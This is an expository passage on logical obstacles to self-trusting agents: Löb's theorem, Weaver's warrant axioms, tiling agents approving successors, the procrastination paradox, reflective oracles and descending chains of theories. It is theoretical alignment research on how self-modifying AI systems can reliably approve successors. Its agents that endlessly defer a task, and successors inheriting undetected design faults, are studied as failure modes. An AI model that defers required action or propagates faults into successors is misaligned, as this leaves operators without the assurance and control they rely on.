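A simple change to the agent's rule fixes both cases without changing its logic. Whenever A licenses an action, the designer lets □A license it too. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the agent acts on □A as it would on A but never infers A from □A. Anyone who trusts the system should accept the wider rule, since if the system is sound and proves □A, then A is provable and therefore true.

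The third case concerns general claims. Suppose the controller may open the valve only if it proves that the pressure stays below the limit in every future minute. It might prove "for every n, it is provable that the pressure stays below the limit in minute n" without having a proof of the general claim. Weaver shows that every consistent system of the usual kind has such gaps. Let S be the system, and let A(g) mean "g is not the code number of a proof of 0 = 1 in S". For any number g, if g does not code such a proof, a finite computation confirms this and S proves A(g). If g does code such a proof, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(g). This argument can be carried out within S, so S proves ∀n □A(n), where ∀n means "for every n". If S could always go from ∀n □A(n) to ∀n A(n), it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

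Letting the agent act on □A doesn't help here. This wider rule requires □(∀n A(n)), a single proof that covers every n, and the agent knows only that each A(n) has its own proof. More computing time may not help either, because the single proof may not exist.

In the last case, the agent proves "A, or A is provable" without knowing which. Weaver's example uses the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved claim about prime numbers. Suppose the builder proves that if the hypothesis is true, the ship won't blow up, and that if it is false, there is a proof that the ship won't blow up. Either possibility would license building the ship under the wider rule, but the builder can prove neither A nor □A, so the rule doesn't permit it. A designer could let a proof of "A or □A" license the action too, but the agent might then prove a more complicated combination that the rule doesn't cover.

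Two broader repairs also fail. One is to ignore the word "provable" whenever the agent checks for a licence. PA proves the true statement "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1". Without the two mentions of proof, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false. The other repair is to add to the system a predicate that means "is true", so that the agent can argue that A is true in either case. If the predicate applies to sentences that contain it, the system is inconsistent, because it can express "this sentence is not true". If the predicate applies only to sentences of the original system, the agent can't use it to vouch for proofs that use the predicate, so the gap between "provable" and "true" remains for those proofs.

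### Weaver's repair: warrant

Weaver replaces truth with *assertibility*. A sentence is assertible, or warranted, if it has a perfect rational justification. In mathematics this means a proof in the informal sense of a fully convincing argument, which need not be a derivation in any particular system. Weaver writes assertibility with a box. Since □ already stands for provability here, W(A) will mean "A is warranted". His axioms for it are:

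1. W(A ∨ B) ↔ W(A) ∨ W(B)
2. W(A ∧ B) ↔ W(A) ∧ W(B)
3. ∃n W(A(n)) → W(∃n A(n))
4. W(∀n A(n)) ↔ ∀n W(A(n))
5. W(A → B) → (W(A) → W(B))
6. A → W(A)

Here ∨ means "or" and ∃n means "for some n". Axiom 4 is the main difference from provability, because it lets an agent combine separate warrants for every n into one warrant for the general claim. Axiom 6, which Weaver calls *capture*, gives every true sentence a warrant. He justifies it with the constructive view of mathematics, in which asserting A means having a proof of A, and anyone who has a proof can recognise it as one.

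Weaver deliberately leaves out the converse, *release*, which is W(A) → A. Release would certify all proofs at once, including proofs that use release, and this leads to a contradiction. Let L be a sentence that means "L is not warranted". If L were true, it would not be warranted, but by capture it would be warranted, so L is false. The six axioms alone take the argument no further. If release were added, W(L) would imply L, which is false, so L would not be warranted. But that is what L means, so L would also be true. Weaver also drops the law of excluded middle ("A or not A") for sentences about warrant, because it would allow a proof that a contradiction is warranted.

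He then takes a formal system S that extends PA and adds these axioms, together with one more, which states that the axioms of the enlarged system are warranted. Call the result S⁺. His Theorem 3.1 is that S⁺ proves

for every sentence A, if S⁺ proves A, then W(A).

The argument goes through a proof line by line. Every axiom is warranted, and by axiom 5 the system's only rule of inference preserves warrant, so the last line is warranted too. Using the theorem, S⁺ can also prove that its own consistency is warranted. By the argument in the third case, S⁺ can prove that every number g is provably not a proof of 0 = 1. Axiom 4 then combines the separate warrants.

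This looks close to what Gödel and Löb ruled out, but S⁺ still can't derive A from W(A). It can't even prove that 0 = 1 lacks a warrant. Weaver points out that any model of S, meaning any structure in which its axioms hold, remains a model when every sentence counts as warranted, so S⁺ can't rule out that calling a sentence "warranted" is uninformative.

Theorem 3.2 gives the missing assurance from outside the system. If S is sound and A is a false sentence of arithmetic, then S⁺ does not prove A, W(A), W(W(A)), or A preceded by any longer string of Ws. To prove this, Weaver builds a collection of sentences that count as false. It starts with the false sentences of arithmetic, and each stage adds "A is warranted" for every A already in the collection. No axiom of S⁺ is ever in the collection, and the rule of inference never derives a sentence in it from sentences outside it, so no theorem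 of S⁺ is in the collection.

An agent that reasons in S⁺ can now follow what Weaver calls the *box rule*, under which W(A) licenses any action that A licenses. This rule covers all four cases. In the table, □ means "provable in S⁺".

| What the agent has proved | Would accepting □A be enough? | How the agent reaches a warrant |
|---|---|---|
| □A, because an assistant reported a proof | Yes | □A → W(A) |
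| □A, but the proof is too long to write out | Yes | □A → W(A) |
| ∀n □A(n) | No | ∀n □A(n) → ∀n W(A(n)) → W(∀n A(n)) |
| A ∨ □A | No | A ∨ □A → W(A) ∨ W(A) → W(A) |

The rule doesn't allow every inference from a statement about proofs. For example, the agent can't derive a warrant for "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1" from "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1". No axiom lets it go from "if there is a warrant for A, there is a warrant for B" to "there is a warrant for 'if A, then B'".

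The box rule's safety depends on S being sound, and consistency is not enough. Weaver's example is PA with the added false axiom "PA is inconsistent", a system that is consistent but unsound. If S is this system, S⁺ proves that 0 = 1 is provable, and therefore that 0 = 1 is warranted. By axiom 5, every other sentence is then warranted too, so an agent that followed the box rule could build any spaceship. The decision to trust S therefore belongs to whoever builds the agent. Weaver adds a way for the agent to make full use of that decision.

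### Trusting a successor

In all four cases, the agent needs permission only for a single action that it takes itself. When an agent delegates, by building a second agent or rewriting its own program, it has to approve whatever the new agent will later decide to do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff study *tiling* agents, which approve the construction of agents very like themselves, with similar goals, so that the same design repeats from one generation to the next like tiles on a floor.

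A maker can't approve a cleverer successor's decisions one at a time, because it can't predict what they will be. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, treat this as a central problem for self-improving agents, whose first version must reason reliably about later versions far more intelligent than itself. The first version therefore has to base its reasoning on the successor's design.

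The suggester-verifier agent shows where such an argument fails. This agent takes an action only if it can check a proof that the action is at least as good as its fallback. Suppose it reasons in a system T and considers an action a that would replace its program with a new suggester-verifier, which checks proofs in a system T′. Fallenstein and Soares describe how the agent would try to prove that a is at least as good as its present fallback. Without a term for the chance that the new program breaks down, the argument is as follows.

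1. The expected utility of a is an average, over everything the new program might observe next, of the expected utility of what it would then do.
2. If the new program always took its own fallback action, this average would be at least the expected utility of the old fallback.
3. The new program's code allows only two possibilities for each observation. It takes its fallback, or it takes an action that T′ proves to be at least as good as its fallback.
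4. So, for each observation, what the new program does is at least as good as its fallback.
5. So a is at least as good as the old fallback.

Steps 1 and 2 are assumptions about the environment, and the agent can read step 3 off the code. Step 4 goes from "T′ proves that the action is at least as good" to "the action is at least as good". Write φ for the claim that a given action is at least as good as the new fallback after a given observation. The agent needs T to prove, for every action and observation,

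if T′ proves φ, then φ.

The agent's designers used the same reasoning to convince themselves that the first version was safe, and they could take step 4 because they believed that the theorems of T were true. The agent can't take that step if T′ is the same system as T, because by Löb's theorem T would have to prove φ outright for every action and every observation. T would then prove that no possible action is worse than the new fallback, which makes the new fallback the worst policy there is. And if T proved of every sentence, including 0 = 1, that the sentence is true if T proves it, T would prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent.

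This is the *Löbian obstacle*. An agent that reasons in a standard system such as ZFC can't use this argument to justify even a trivial change to its program if the changed program will still act on proofs in ZFC.

Weaver suggests avoiding the obstacle by forbidding the second agent to act. It may search for proofs and report them, but the first agent decides what to do with them, so the problem becomes the same as the reporting assistant's. For a program that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change. The tank's controller could install a much better proof searcher but keep the routine that checks proofs and moves the valve. The program then can't improve the part that acts, which seems a minor drawback for a valve controller but could be a major one for a system that needs to act faster than its old checking routine allows.

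### A tower with seven floors

If T and T′ can't be the same, the simplest solution is to make T stronger than T′. Fallenstein and Soares describe a tower of systems, an idea they credit to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Let T₀ be ZFC. T₁ is ZFC plus axioms stating that whatever ZFC proves is true, T₂ adds the corresponding axioms about T₁, and so on. No system has such axioms about itself, so Löb's theorem causes no problem. All of the systems are consistent if a certain very large infinite set, a strongly inaccessible cardinal, exists. Set theorists usually make the same assumption to prove that ZFC is consistent.

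An agent that reasons in T₇ can use the five-step argument to approve a successor that reasons in T₆. That successor can approve one that reasons in T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent reasons in T₀. T₀ doesn't let it infer that a statement is true from a proof in any system in the tower, so the agent can't justify another rewrite this way.

Starting higher would allow more rewrites, but their number would still be finite and somebody would have to choose it beforehand. Each generation also accepts fewer proofs than its maker did, even though the rewrites were meant to be improvements. Fallenstein and Soares don't consider the tower a satisfactory solution, but they hope it points towards a better one. Some later constructions let an agent approve an endless line of successors, but they limit the kinds of claim each may trust.

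### Licences that count down

Weaver's solution uses the same system for every generation and changes what licenses an action. A box rule that each agent can apply repeatedly isn't enough, because a successor that follows it might act on W(A), W(W(A)) or any longer string. Its maker therefore can't say in advance how many Ws will cover everything the successor may do.

Weaver therefore fixes the number of Ws each agent requires. Wᵏ(B) is B with k Ws in front, where B is the claim that the spaceship won't blow up. In the MIRI interview, he starts with an agent that accepts W⁹(B) as sufficient reason to build the ship. It may build a successor that accepts only W⁸(B). If the successor acts, it has proved W⁸(B). By Theorem 3.1, anything provable is warranted, so W⁹(B) follows, which is enough for the first agent. The successor can build an agent that requires W⁷(B), and so on down. The maker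 also has to prove that its successor will act at all, since a machine that does nothing would still comply with its rule. Weaver suggests that this may be easy if there is a slow, certain way to reach the goal and the successor's task is to find a faster one.

A chain that starts at nine eventually ends, as the tower does. To get an endless chain, Weaver adds new constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on to the system, with the axiom κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1 for each i. The first agent needs κ₁ Ws in front of its goal, the next needs κ₂, and each number is one less than the one before.

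Ordinary whole numbers can't behave like this, because counting down by one from any of them eventually reaches zero. But the axioms don't contradict each other. A proof of a contradiction would be finite and so could use only finitely many of them, and ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite part of the list. The constants therefore stand for *nonstandard* numbers, which obey the rules of arithmetic but are larger than every ordinary number. Since no κ has a definite value, only their order distinguishes κ₁ from κ₂, and the later agents can prove as much as the earlier ones.

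The guarantee for the last agent in such a chain is less clear. Theorem 3.2 rules out false sentences behind any ordinary number of Ws, and Weaver assumes, without proving it, that a version of the theorem carries over to the enlarged system. He suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number, and calls the system "admittedly nonstandard". In the interview he mentions a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that makes precise the idea that only nonstandard solutions are possible. The worry is that each agent in an endless chain might hand the job to the next, so that nobody does it. Weaver thinks "something essential is missing" from the way researchers have posed the problem.

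### Why the Gödel machine is caught too

The Gödel machine switches to a new program only after proving that the switch is worthwhile. Because of the Löbian obstacle, it can't prove that the proofs of another Gödel machine using the same formal system will lead to good decisions. It could switch to machines with ever weaker systems, but Fallenstein and Soares regard that as undesirable.

The Gödel machine also has a difficulty that an agent with a simple fallback avoids. The value of a fallback such as "do nothing" may be easy to work out. But a Gödel machine that doesn't switch programs remains a Gödel machine, and its later behaviour depends on what its system proves. The machine can't prove that its system is consistent, so it can't rule out that some future proof will exploit an inconsistency. An inconsistent system proves every target theorem, so the machine might then accept any program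 its searcher happened to suggest, including the best one possible. Fallenstein and Soares therefore conclude that the machine can't prove that any switch is strictly better than waiting.

It would be odd for a machine to pass up a real improvement for that reason, but its rule requires a proof, however unlikely the mistake is. Schmidhuber's relaxed theorem, with ≥ in place of >, doesn't remove the difficulty, since the ideal program might be better than the proposed one. A proof does seem possible when delay would rule out the good results. If Schmidhuber's agent with the empty fridge has to leave this minute to reach the shop before it closes, no program it might accept later can get food from that shop tonight, whether or not its system is consistent.

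### Is the trust inside the logic or outside it?

Some critics think the obstacle comes from mistakenly requiring a proof of the logic's soundness within the logic itself. They argue that every agent that acts on proofs already relies on the belief that its logic is sound, because otherwise it would have no reason to act on its own theorems. This belief links sentences in the logic to facts in the world, so it can't be a theorem of the logic. It is a *metalogical* belief, meaning a belief about the logic that is held outside it, and it applies to proofs from any source. The controller trusts its own proofs about the valve because it believes its system is sound, so it should also trust another program's proofs in that system. On this view, Löb's theorem shows only that the logic can't state its own connection to the world, and people reason well without such a statement.

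Defenders of the obstacle reply by asking what the critics' agent would do differently. Suppose the designer adds the belief as an axiom, "L is sound", where L is the agent's logic. If L is sound, this is harmless and gives a stronger logic, L′, which can prove that L is sound. But L′ can't prove its own soundness, so the agent can now rely on agents that use L but not on agents that use L′, including copies of itself. If the axiom also covers itself, the system becomes inconsistent. If the designer adds no axiom, the original derivation still applies and the agent still refuses to build its successor.

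The critics answer that the second agent needs no beliefs. It could manipulate symbols without understanding them, and the first agent would still have what it needs as long as the second produced valid proofs in L.

That answer is right for an assistant, and the rule that lets □A license whatever A licenses implements it. The belief in soundness is then part of the agent's rule of action, where Löb's theorem doesn't apply. But the critics have not supplied a rule for a successor that will act without reporting back. The five-step argument has to end in a proof, and a belief held outside the logic can't be a step in that proof. A designer could write a special rule, such as "you may build any agent that acts only on proofs in L and builds only agents with this same restriction". That would permit an endless series of copies, but it would also stop every later generation from improving its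 logic, and it would cover only the kinds of successor the designer had thought of.

Others doubt that the obstacle matters in practice. General theorems show that no method can settle every question about every program, but the cases they rely on rarely come up, and programmers prove useful facts about software all the time. One reply is that self-improvement requires unusual reliability. If a system rewrites itself a billion times and each rewrite has a one in a million chance of a serious error, about a thousand serious errors will follow, so ordinary confidence in each step isn't enough. But a low error rate doesn't require the system to prove that its own logic is sound. A proof checker that never gets rewritten could examine every change, and the Löbian obstacle would arise only if the system tried to replace the checker. A reader of *seeking collaborators*, a post about Demski's research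 on tiling, would similarly prefer work that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm and lets the rest of the AI become very powerful, since it may be easier to argue that such an AI will keep its desirable properties.

### Logics of knowledge and belief

The obstacle isn't limited to formal proof. Philosophers and game theorists describe agents with logics in which K(A) means "the agent knows A" and B(A) means "the agent believes A". Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, shows that the most popular of these logics run into Löb's theorem as soon as the agent can consider sentences about its own knowledge or belief. Besides such sentences, the theorem needs three assumptions, given here for belief:

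- If the agent believes A → B and believes A, it believes B.
- If A is a theorem, the agent believes A.
- If the agent believes A, it believes that it believes A.

The standard logic of belief has all three and adds that the agent never believes a contradiction, in symbols B(⊥) → ⊥. Since that is a theorem, the agent believes it. Löb's theorem for belief then gives B(⊥), so the agent does believe a contradiction. The standard logic of knowledge has a similar problem. It has the axiom K(A) → A, because nobody can know something false, and Löb's theorem then implies that the agent knows every sentence.

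Ahrenbach keeps K(A) → A but drops the assumption that agents who know something know that they know it, and likewise for belief. He replaces it with a different axiom in each of two "Löb-safe" logics. In one, an agent that believes A doesn't believe that it doesn't know A. In the other, which has a weaker axiom, an agent that believes A doesn't know that it doesn't know A. He proves that Löb's theorem no longer follows for belief, and argues that these agents are more realistic because people often don't know whether they know something.

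The change doesn't go far enough for an agent that can form every sentence Ahrenbach wants it to form. Let D be the sentence "the agent does not know D". If the agent knew D, then D would be true, because knowledge implies truth, and so the agent would not know D. The agent therefore doesn't know D, which means that D is true. This argument proves D, and both of Ahrenbach's logics keep the rule that the agent knows every theorem, so the agent also knows D. The contradiction doesn't depend on Löb's theorem or the assumption that Ahrenbach removed. Weaver avoids the same contradiction by leaving out release. Ahrenbach considers dropping K(A) → A but declines, on the grounds that the whole history of Western philosophy treats knowledge as true. That objection doesn't apply to Weaver, who works with warrant, a notion that nobody had claimed would imply truth.

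### Trust without a proof requirement

An agent that estimates probabilities doesn't have to prove that its successor is safe. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, which suggested that such agents might approve their successors more easily. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) follows up this suggestion for agents that maximise expected utility.

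By their definition, one agent trusts another if it would not want to modify the other, given the chance. An agent's design tiles if the agent always trusts its later selves in this sense. The definition also covers trust between people and AI systems. People can trust an AI system if they would have no reason to want it to be different, and an AI system trusts its operators if it is content to let them make their own decisions, including a decision to shut it down.

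Demski and colleagues' first theorem concerns an agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) and chooses a whole policy at once. If only the agent's outward behaviour affects its utility, then for any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same behaviour without the rewriting and does equally well. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every choice in advance, so the agent never has to trust a later decision. A real agent does new thinking when it meets a new situation.

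So they turn to an older version of UDT, which chooses one action at a time. This agent can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a green or a red button and erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows each time whether this is the first or the second choice, so it can treat the other choice as separate. If it thinks the other choice is green with probability p, pressing green is worth 10p and pressing red is worth 5(1 − p). It therefore presses red whenever p is below one third, and can end up with $5 instead of $10, which would give it a good reason to rewrite itself.

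Demski and colleagues prove that the agent has no strict preference for rewriting itself if the situation is free of such problems and some further conditions hold. Each rewrite may change only one future choice and may not force further rewrites. The agent must know that it will later take whichever action it then expects to be best, though it need not know which one. The strongest condition is "Faith in Joint Argmax". Roughly, an agent that supposes only that its later choice will be the best one must expect at least as much utility as if it could name that choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and admit that the condition comes close to assuming what a theory of trust should explain. They call all these results "mathematical sketches".

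*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens that condition by allowing the agent's estimate of its later choice to fall short by some amount ε. It shows that this error doesn't grow through the proof, so a rewrite can look better than the best alternative by at most ε. For an agent that learns over many rounds, it argues that the average error falls towards zero under further conditions. One of these is that the agent's choices in different situations are statistically independent. The agent can do without this independence if it settles for less than the best policy or accepts an obligation to explore.

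An average is also a weak assurance for an agent that may rewrite itself. The average error can go to zero even if the agent occasionally makes a large error, and one large error may be enough to remove the part of the program that would have corrected it. Demski and colleagues note a related limit on learning: an agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because it will never have seen all the consequences. These theorems also show only that the agent has no wish to change its design, not that its actions are good. If the design has a fault that the agent's utility function doesn't register, the agent will trust successors that keep the fault.

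## Putting a task off because it is guaranteed to get done

The Löbian obstacle keeps an agent from approving a successor that acts on proofs in the same formal system. If a designer removes the obstacle by letting the agent trust those proofs, a different problem appears, which Fallenstein and Soares call the *procrastination paradox*. Their agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its program stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons as follows.

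1. Suppose I don't press the button now.
2. At the next step, I will either press it or have a proof that a press will come later.
3. In both cases, the press happens.
4. So I don't need to press the button now.

The agent does nothing. At the next step it is in the same situation, reasons the same way and does nothing again, so it never presses the button.

Unlike someone who accepts the Idle Argument, this agent knows that somebody has to act, but it wrongly expects a later version of itself to do so. Each version relies on the next version's assurance, and none of these assurances rests on an actual press, so the reasoning resembles a proof by induction without a base case.

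### The step that trusts the next proof

Fallenstein and Soares formalize the argument with their suggester-verifier agent, whose fallback here is to press the button. Pressing has an expected utility of 1. The expected utility of waiting, EU(wait), equals that of whatever the agent does at the next step. To wait, the agent must prove in its system T that EU(wait) ≥ 1. The proof is short if T lets the agent trust its own theorems.

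1. By its code, the agent's next action is either to press or to do something that T proves to have a value of at least 1.
2. If it presses, the value is 1.
3. If T proves that the action has a value of at least 1, then it does have a value of at least 1.
4. So the next action has a value of at least 1 in either case, and therefore EU(wait) ≥ 1.

Step 3 assumes that the successor's theorems are true. The other steps use only the agent's code and the definition of EU. If the agent always waits, that definition reduces to EU(wait) = EU(wait), which is true whatever the value of EU(wait), so it can't reveal the mistake.

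Fallenstein and Soares point out that the informal argument doesn't depend on formal logic. It needs only enough trust in the successor's reasoning, so it could also mislead agents that don't use proofs. This responds to the objection that the argument adds nothing to Löb's theorem, which already implies that a system that asserts that all its own theorems are true is inconsistent and so proves everything.

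An agent that reasons in ZFC can't take step 3, so this argument for waiting fails and the agent presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as what solves the procrastination paradox in ZFC.

No other proof could make the agent wait either, provided that ZFC is sound. Let EU(wait) be 1 if the agent presses at some later step and 0 if it never does. If the suggester returned a valid proof that EU(wait) ≥ 1, the agent would wait, and because its situation never changes, it would wait forever. EU(wait) would then be 0, and ZFC would have proved something false. So no such proof exists, and the agent presses. Waiting one step would have done no harm, because the same program would have pressed the button at the next step, but the agent acts in time only because its suggester can't prove this.

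### Endless chains of trust

The tower of ever weaker systems lets an agent trust its successor without trusting its own system, but the tower has a bottom. A designer might hope for an endless version, in which every system vouches for the next. Yudkowsky, in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about such chains:

If T₀, T₁, T₂, … all extend PA, and each Tᵢ proves that Tᵢ₊₁ is sound, then every Tᵢ has only nonstandard models.

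A nonstandard model also contains numbers like Weaver's κ₁, so the theorem means that each of these systems, even if consistent, proves something false about the ordinary natural numbers.

We can prove this using the button. The agents are numbered, and agent i reasons in Tᵢ. It waits if Tᵢ proves "some agent after i presses the button", and otherwise it presses.

1. Tᵢ can read off the next agent's rule that either agent i+1 presses or Tᵢ₊₁ proves that some agent after i+1 presses.
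2. Tᵢ proves that Tᵢ₊₁ is sound. So if Tᵢ₊₁ proves that some agent after i+1 presses, one does.
3. Either way, some agent after i presses. Tᵢ has now proved this, so agent i waits.
4. The same argument applies to every i. All the agents wait, so what each system proved is false.

The argument requires a formula of arithmetic that defines the whole chain. Any chain meets this condition if a machine could write out the axioms of each successor in turn.

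In a nonstandard model, some agent does press the button, but that agent's number is larger than every ordinary number. The agents never run into a contradiction because the press could still lie ahead at every step they reach.

Consistent chains of this kind exist. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) explains that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff built one in 2013 and that Albert Visser had built a similar one in 1988. The theorem shows that such a chain can't also be sound, and it confirms the worry about Weaver's endless countdown of warrants.

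### Certainty without a press

An agent that uses probabilities might seem safer, since it could keep a little doubt about its successors. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presents an idea of Paul Christiano's for a system that can describe its own beliefs. No consistent system of the usual kind can define truth for its own sentences, but one may be able to describe the probabilities it assigns, if it gives up exactness. Let P(φ) be the probability that the system assigns to the sentence φ. The main principle is

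if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The sentence "you assign this sentence a probability below 30%" is true if you assign it 29% and false if you assign it 30%. Christiano's system assigns it almost exactly 30%. The system is certain that the probability it assigns is between 29.99% and 30.01%, but uncertain whether it is below 30%.

According to the post that announced the idea, nobody had yet shown how a self-modifying agent could use it. Fallenstein later examined the question, and Fallenstein and Soares report that the system is subject to almost the same form of the procrastination paradox as proof-based systems are.

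The failure is easier to follow with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if the program itself consults the oracle. Let bᵢ be the probability, according to the oracle, that agent i or a later agent presses the button. Each agent i has to press if bᵢ₊₁ is below 1, and may either press or not if bᵢ₊₁ is 1.

If bᵢ were below 1, bᵢ₊₁ would be too, because a press by agent i+1 or later also counts towards bᵢ. Agent i would then have to press, which would make bᵢ equal to 1. So the oracle must give bᵢ = 1 for every i. But then no agent has to press, and the oracle's answers remain consistent if none does, even though every agent is certain that a press will come.

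No program returns a result that contradicts the oracle. The program that looks for a button press from agent i onward checks agent i and then runs the same search from agent i+1, so it never finishes if nobody presses. In both frameworks, researchers can build agents that press the button, but those agents don't trust their successors in the way that made the frameworks attractive.

### A last chance to act

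The simplest remedy is a base case. If the agents know that step 100 is the last chance to press the button, the agent at step 100 has no successor to rely on, so it presses. The agent at step 99 can then wait safely, and so can all the agents before it. More generally, a relation between agents and successors is *well-founded* if no line of successors can go on forever, so some agent eventually has to act. The finite tower is also well-founded, because the agent at the bottom can't justify leaving the job to another agent.

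Instead of the designer fixing the number of steps, the first agent could choose any whole number after seeing the task, as long as every successor gets a lower one. The number of rewrites would still be finite. Agents that don't care about timing may also leave the task to the last successor, and if that agent breaks down, the button won't be pressed.

Some readers doubt that the paradox matters, because no real agent can pass a task on forever. One reply is that people see immediately that somebody has to press the button at some point, even in an endless case, so a theory that doesn't capture this leaves out something important about reasoning. A more practical reply is that a last step helps only if the agents know about it and use it in their reasoning. Suppose the tank's controller has to test the relief valve once and doesn't know when the factory will replace the controller. Even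 if its working life lasted only ten years, it could put off the test at every step.

### Making late rewards count for less

Under the button goal, a press after a million steps is worth as much as a press now, but never pressing is worth nothing. Discounting removes this sudden drop between a very late press and no press by making later rewards worth less. If each step of delay reduces the value of a press by a tenth, a press after t steps is worth 0.9ᵗ. Pressing now is worth 1 and pressing at the next step is worth 0.9, so an agent with no other reason to wait presses now.

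Discounting also limits how long a false promise can go unrefuted. Suppose a successor promises that waiting will be worth at least 0.5. If nobody presses at steps 0 to 6, the most anyone can still achieve is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, which refutes the promise.

However, discounting changes the goal. It implies that a good civilisation that lasts long enough and then dies out is almost as valuable as one that lasts forever. Someone who rejects this implication shouldn't accept discounting merely because it makes the proofs work.

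### Trusting a successor only about disasters

Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes an endless chain, found with Christiano, that keeps every system sound by having each system trust the next one less. The systems are

Tₙ = PA + "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".

If ZFC is consistent, no number codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. For any particular n, PA can prove this by a mechanical check, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. But PA can't prove it for all n at once, because that would prove that ZFC is consistent. PA therefore can't prove that every system in the chain proves the consistency of the next one.

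This gap is unavoidable. According to Łełyk and Walsh, the logicians Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay had already shown that a program can list a chain of sound systems, each of which proves the next one consistent. They had also shown that PA can't prove, for any such chain, that every system in it proves the next one consistent.

Fallenstein shows that T₀ is consistent, assuming that ZFC is, by first reasoning inside ZFC.

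1. Suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Then some smallest number n codes a proof of a contradiction.
2. For that n, the "if" clause in the extra axiom is false, so the axiom adds nothing and Tₙ is equivalent to PA.
3. Tₙ₋₁ is then equivalent to PA plus "PA is consistent". Each earlier system adds the consistency of the one after it, so T₀ is the top of a finite tower. ZFC proves that all the systems in this tower are consistent.
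4. ZFC has therefore proved "if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent", which is equivalent to "if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent".

If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove that it was, and from this prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent. If T₁ were inconsistent, T₀ could prove that as well, so T₀ would be inconsistent. The same argument applies to each later system in turn. Since all the systems are consistent, all the extra axioms are true, and every system is sound.

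Each system proves everything the next one proves, and also that the next one is consistent, so each successor is slightly weaker than its maker. Fallenstein finds that by one standard measure of strength, the proof-theoretic ordinal, the decline stops after finitely many steps, because these ordinals can't decrease forever. The chain therefore allows any number of rewrites.

### Why "never" is easier to trust than "eventually"

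In Fallenstein's chain, an agent can rely on its successor's proofs of claims of the form "at every time, nothing bad has happened yet". If such a claim is false, something bad has happened by some particular time, and PA can prove the claim false as long as a computer can check what has happened by any given time. A system that extends PA and also proved the claim would then be inconsistent. So an agent that knows only that its successor's system is consistent can conclude that every such claim the system proves is true. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world".

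A consistent system can prove "the press happens at some time" even if nobody ever presses the button. Checking any particular time shows only that nobody has pressed it yet, and no number of such checks refutes the claim. Similarly, PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" proves that some number codes a contradiction. An agent in Fallenstein's chain can't use its successor's proof of a later press as a reason to wait. If its fallback is to press, and it finds no other proof in favour of waiting, it presses.

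A disaster also happens at a particular time, so only finitely many agents could have prevented it. Suppose somebody has to open the tank's valve before the pressure reaches the limit, and each version of the controller waits only if it proves that the pressure will never reach the limit. The versions may leave the job to one another for some time. But their proof systems are sound, so whenever one waits, a later version will open the valve in time. If waiting would make it too late, a version can't have such a proof, so it opens the valve.

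Fallenstein and Soares use discounting to put more general goals into this form. Their agent has to prove that the total discounted reward of an action is at least that of the fallback. This is equivalent to the claim that, for all times t and t′,

(reward from the action up to t) + (the most it could still earn after t) ≥ (reward from the fallback up to t′).

If the action's total were lower, some finite t and t′ would be enough to show it. The comparison is therefore a "never" claim, that no t and t′ will ever show the action to be worse. If the rewards and discount factors are computable fractions, an agent in a chain of this kind can trust its successor's proofs of such comparisons.

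### Some "eventually" claims survive

The limits of trust don't exactly match the distinction between "never" and "eventually" claims. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) describes a chain of systems, again one that a program can list, in which no system proves a false claim of the form "at some time, this checkable event happens". Each system also proves that the next one never proves such a false claim.

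Suppose the agents use that chain, and each searches for a limited time and waits only if it finds a proof that a later agent will press. A computer can then check whether an agent presses, so any such proof must be correct. The button therefore gets pressed, which means that some agent fails to find a proof within its limit, though this could take an extremely long time.

This guarantee doesn't cover the agents in the proof of the 2013 theorem, because their searches have no limit. For them, "some later agent presses" means that for some later agent, no proof of any length exists. This claim has the form "for some x, for every y", and no finite check can confirm it. Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no program can list an endless chain of systems in which each system is right about claims of this form and proves that the next one is too. Łełyk and Walsh showed that such chains exist if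 the list doesn't have to be computable, but a machine that has to build its own successor couldn't follow one.

| What the successor proves | Can an endless, computable chain be right about such claims and trust the next system about them? |
|---|---|
| The pressure never exceeds the limit | Yes, and knowing that the next system is consistent is enough |
| Somebody tests the valve at some time | Yes, but the next system must be more than consistent |
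| From some time on, the pressure stays below the limit for good | No |

A designer who wants a task done can often avoid the harder cases by setting a deadline. The goal "somebody tests the valve at some time" becomes "day 30 never passes without a completed test", which a missed deadline would refute. The designer then has to choose the date, and the agent has to prove that its successors can meet it.

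## From the model in the proof to the world

Suppose the tank's controller has no logical difficulties left. It finds a proof that the pressure will stay below the limit if it opens the valve. The proof passes the checker and doesn't depend on what the controller will decide. The controller opens the valve, and the tank bursts anyway. There are several possible explanations:

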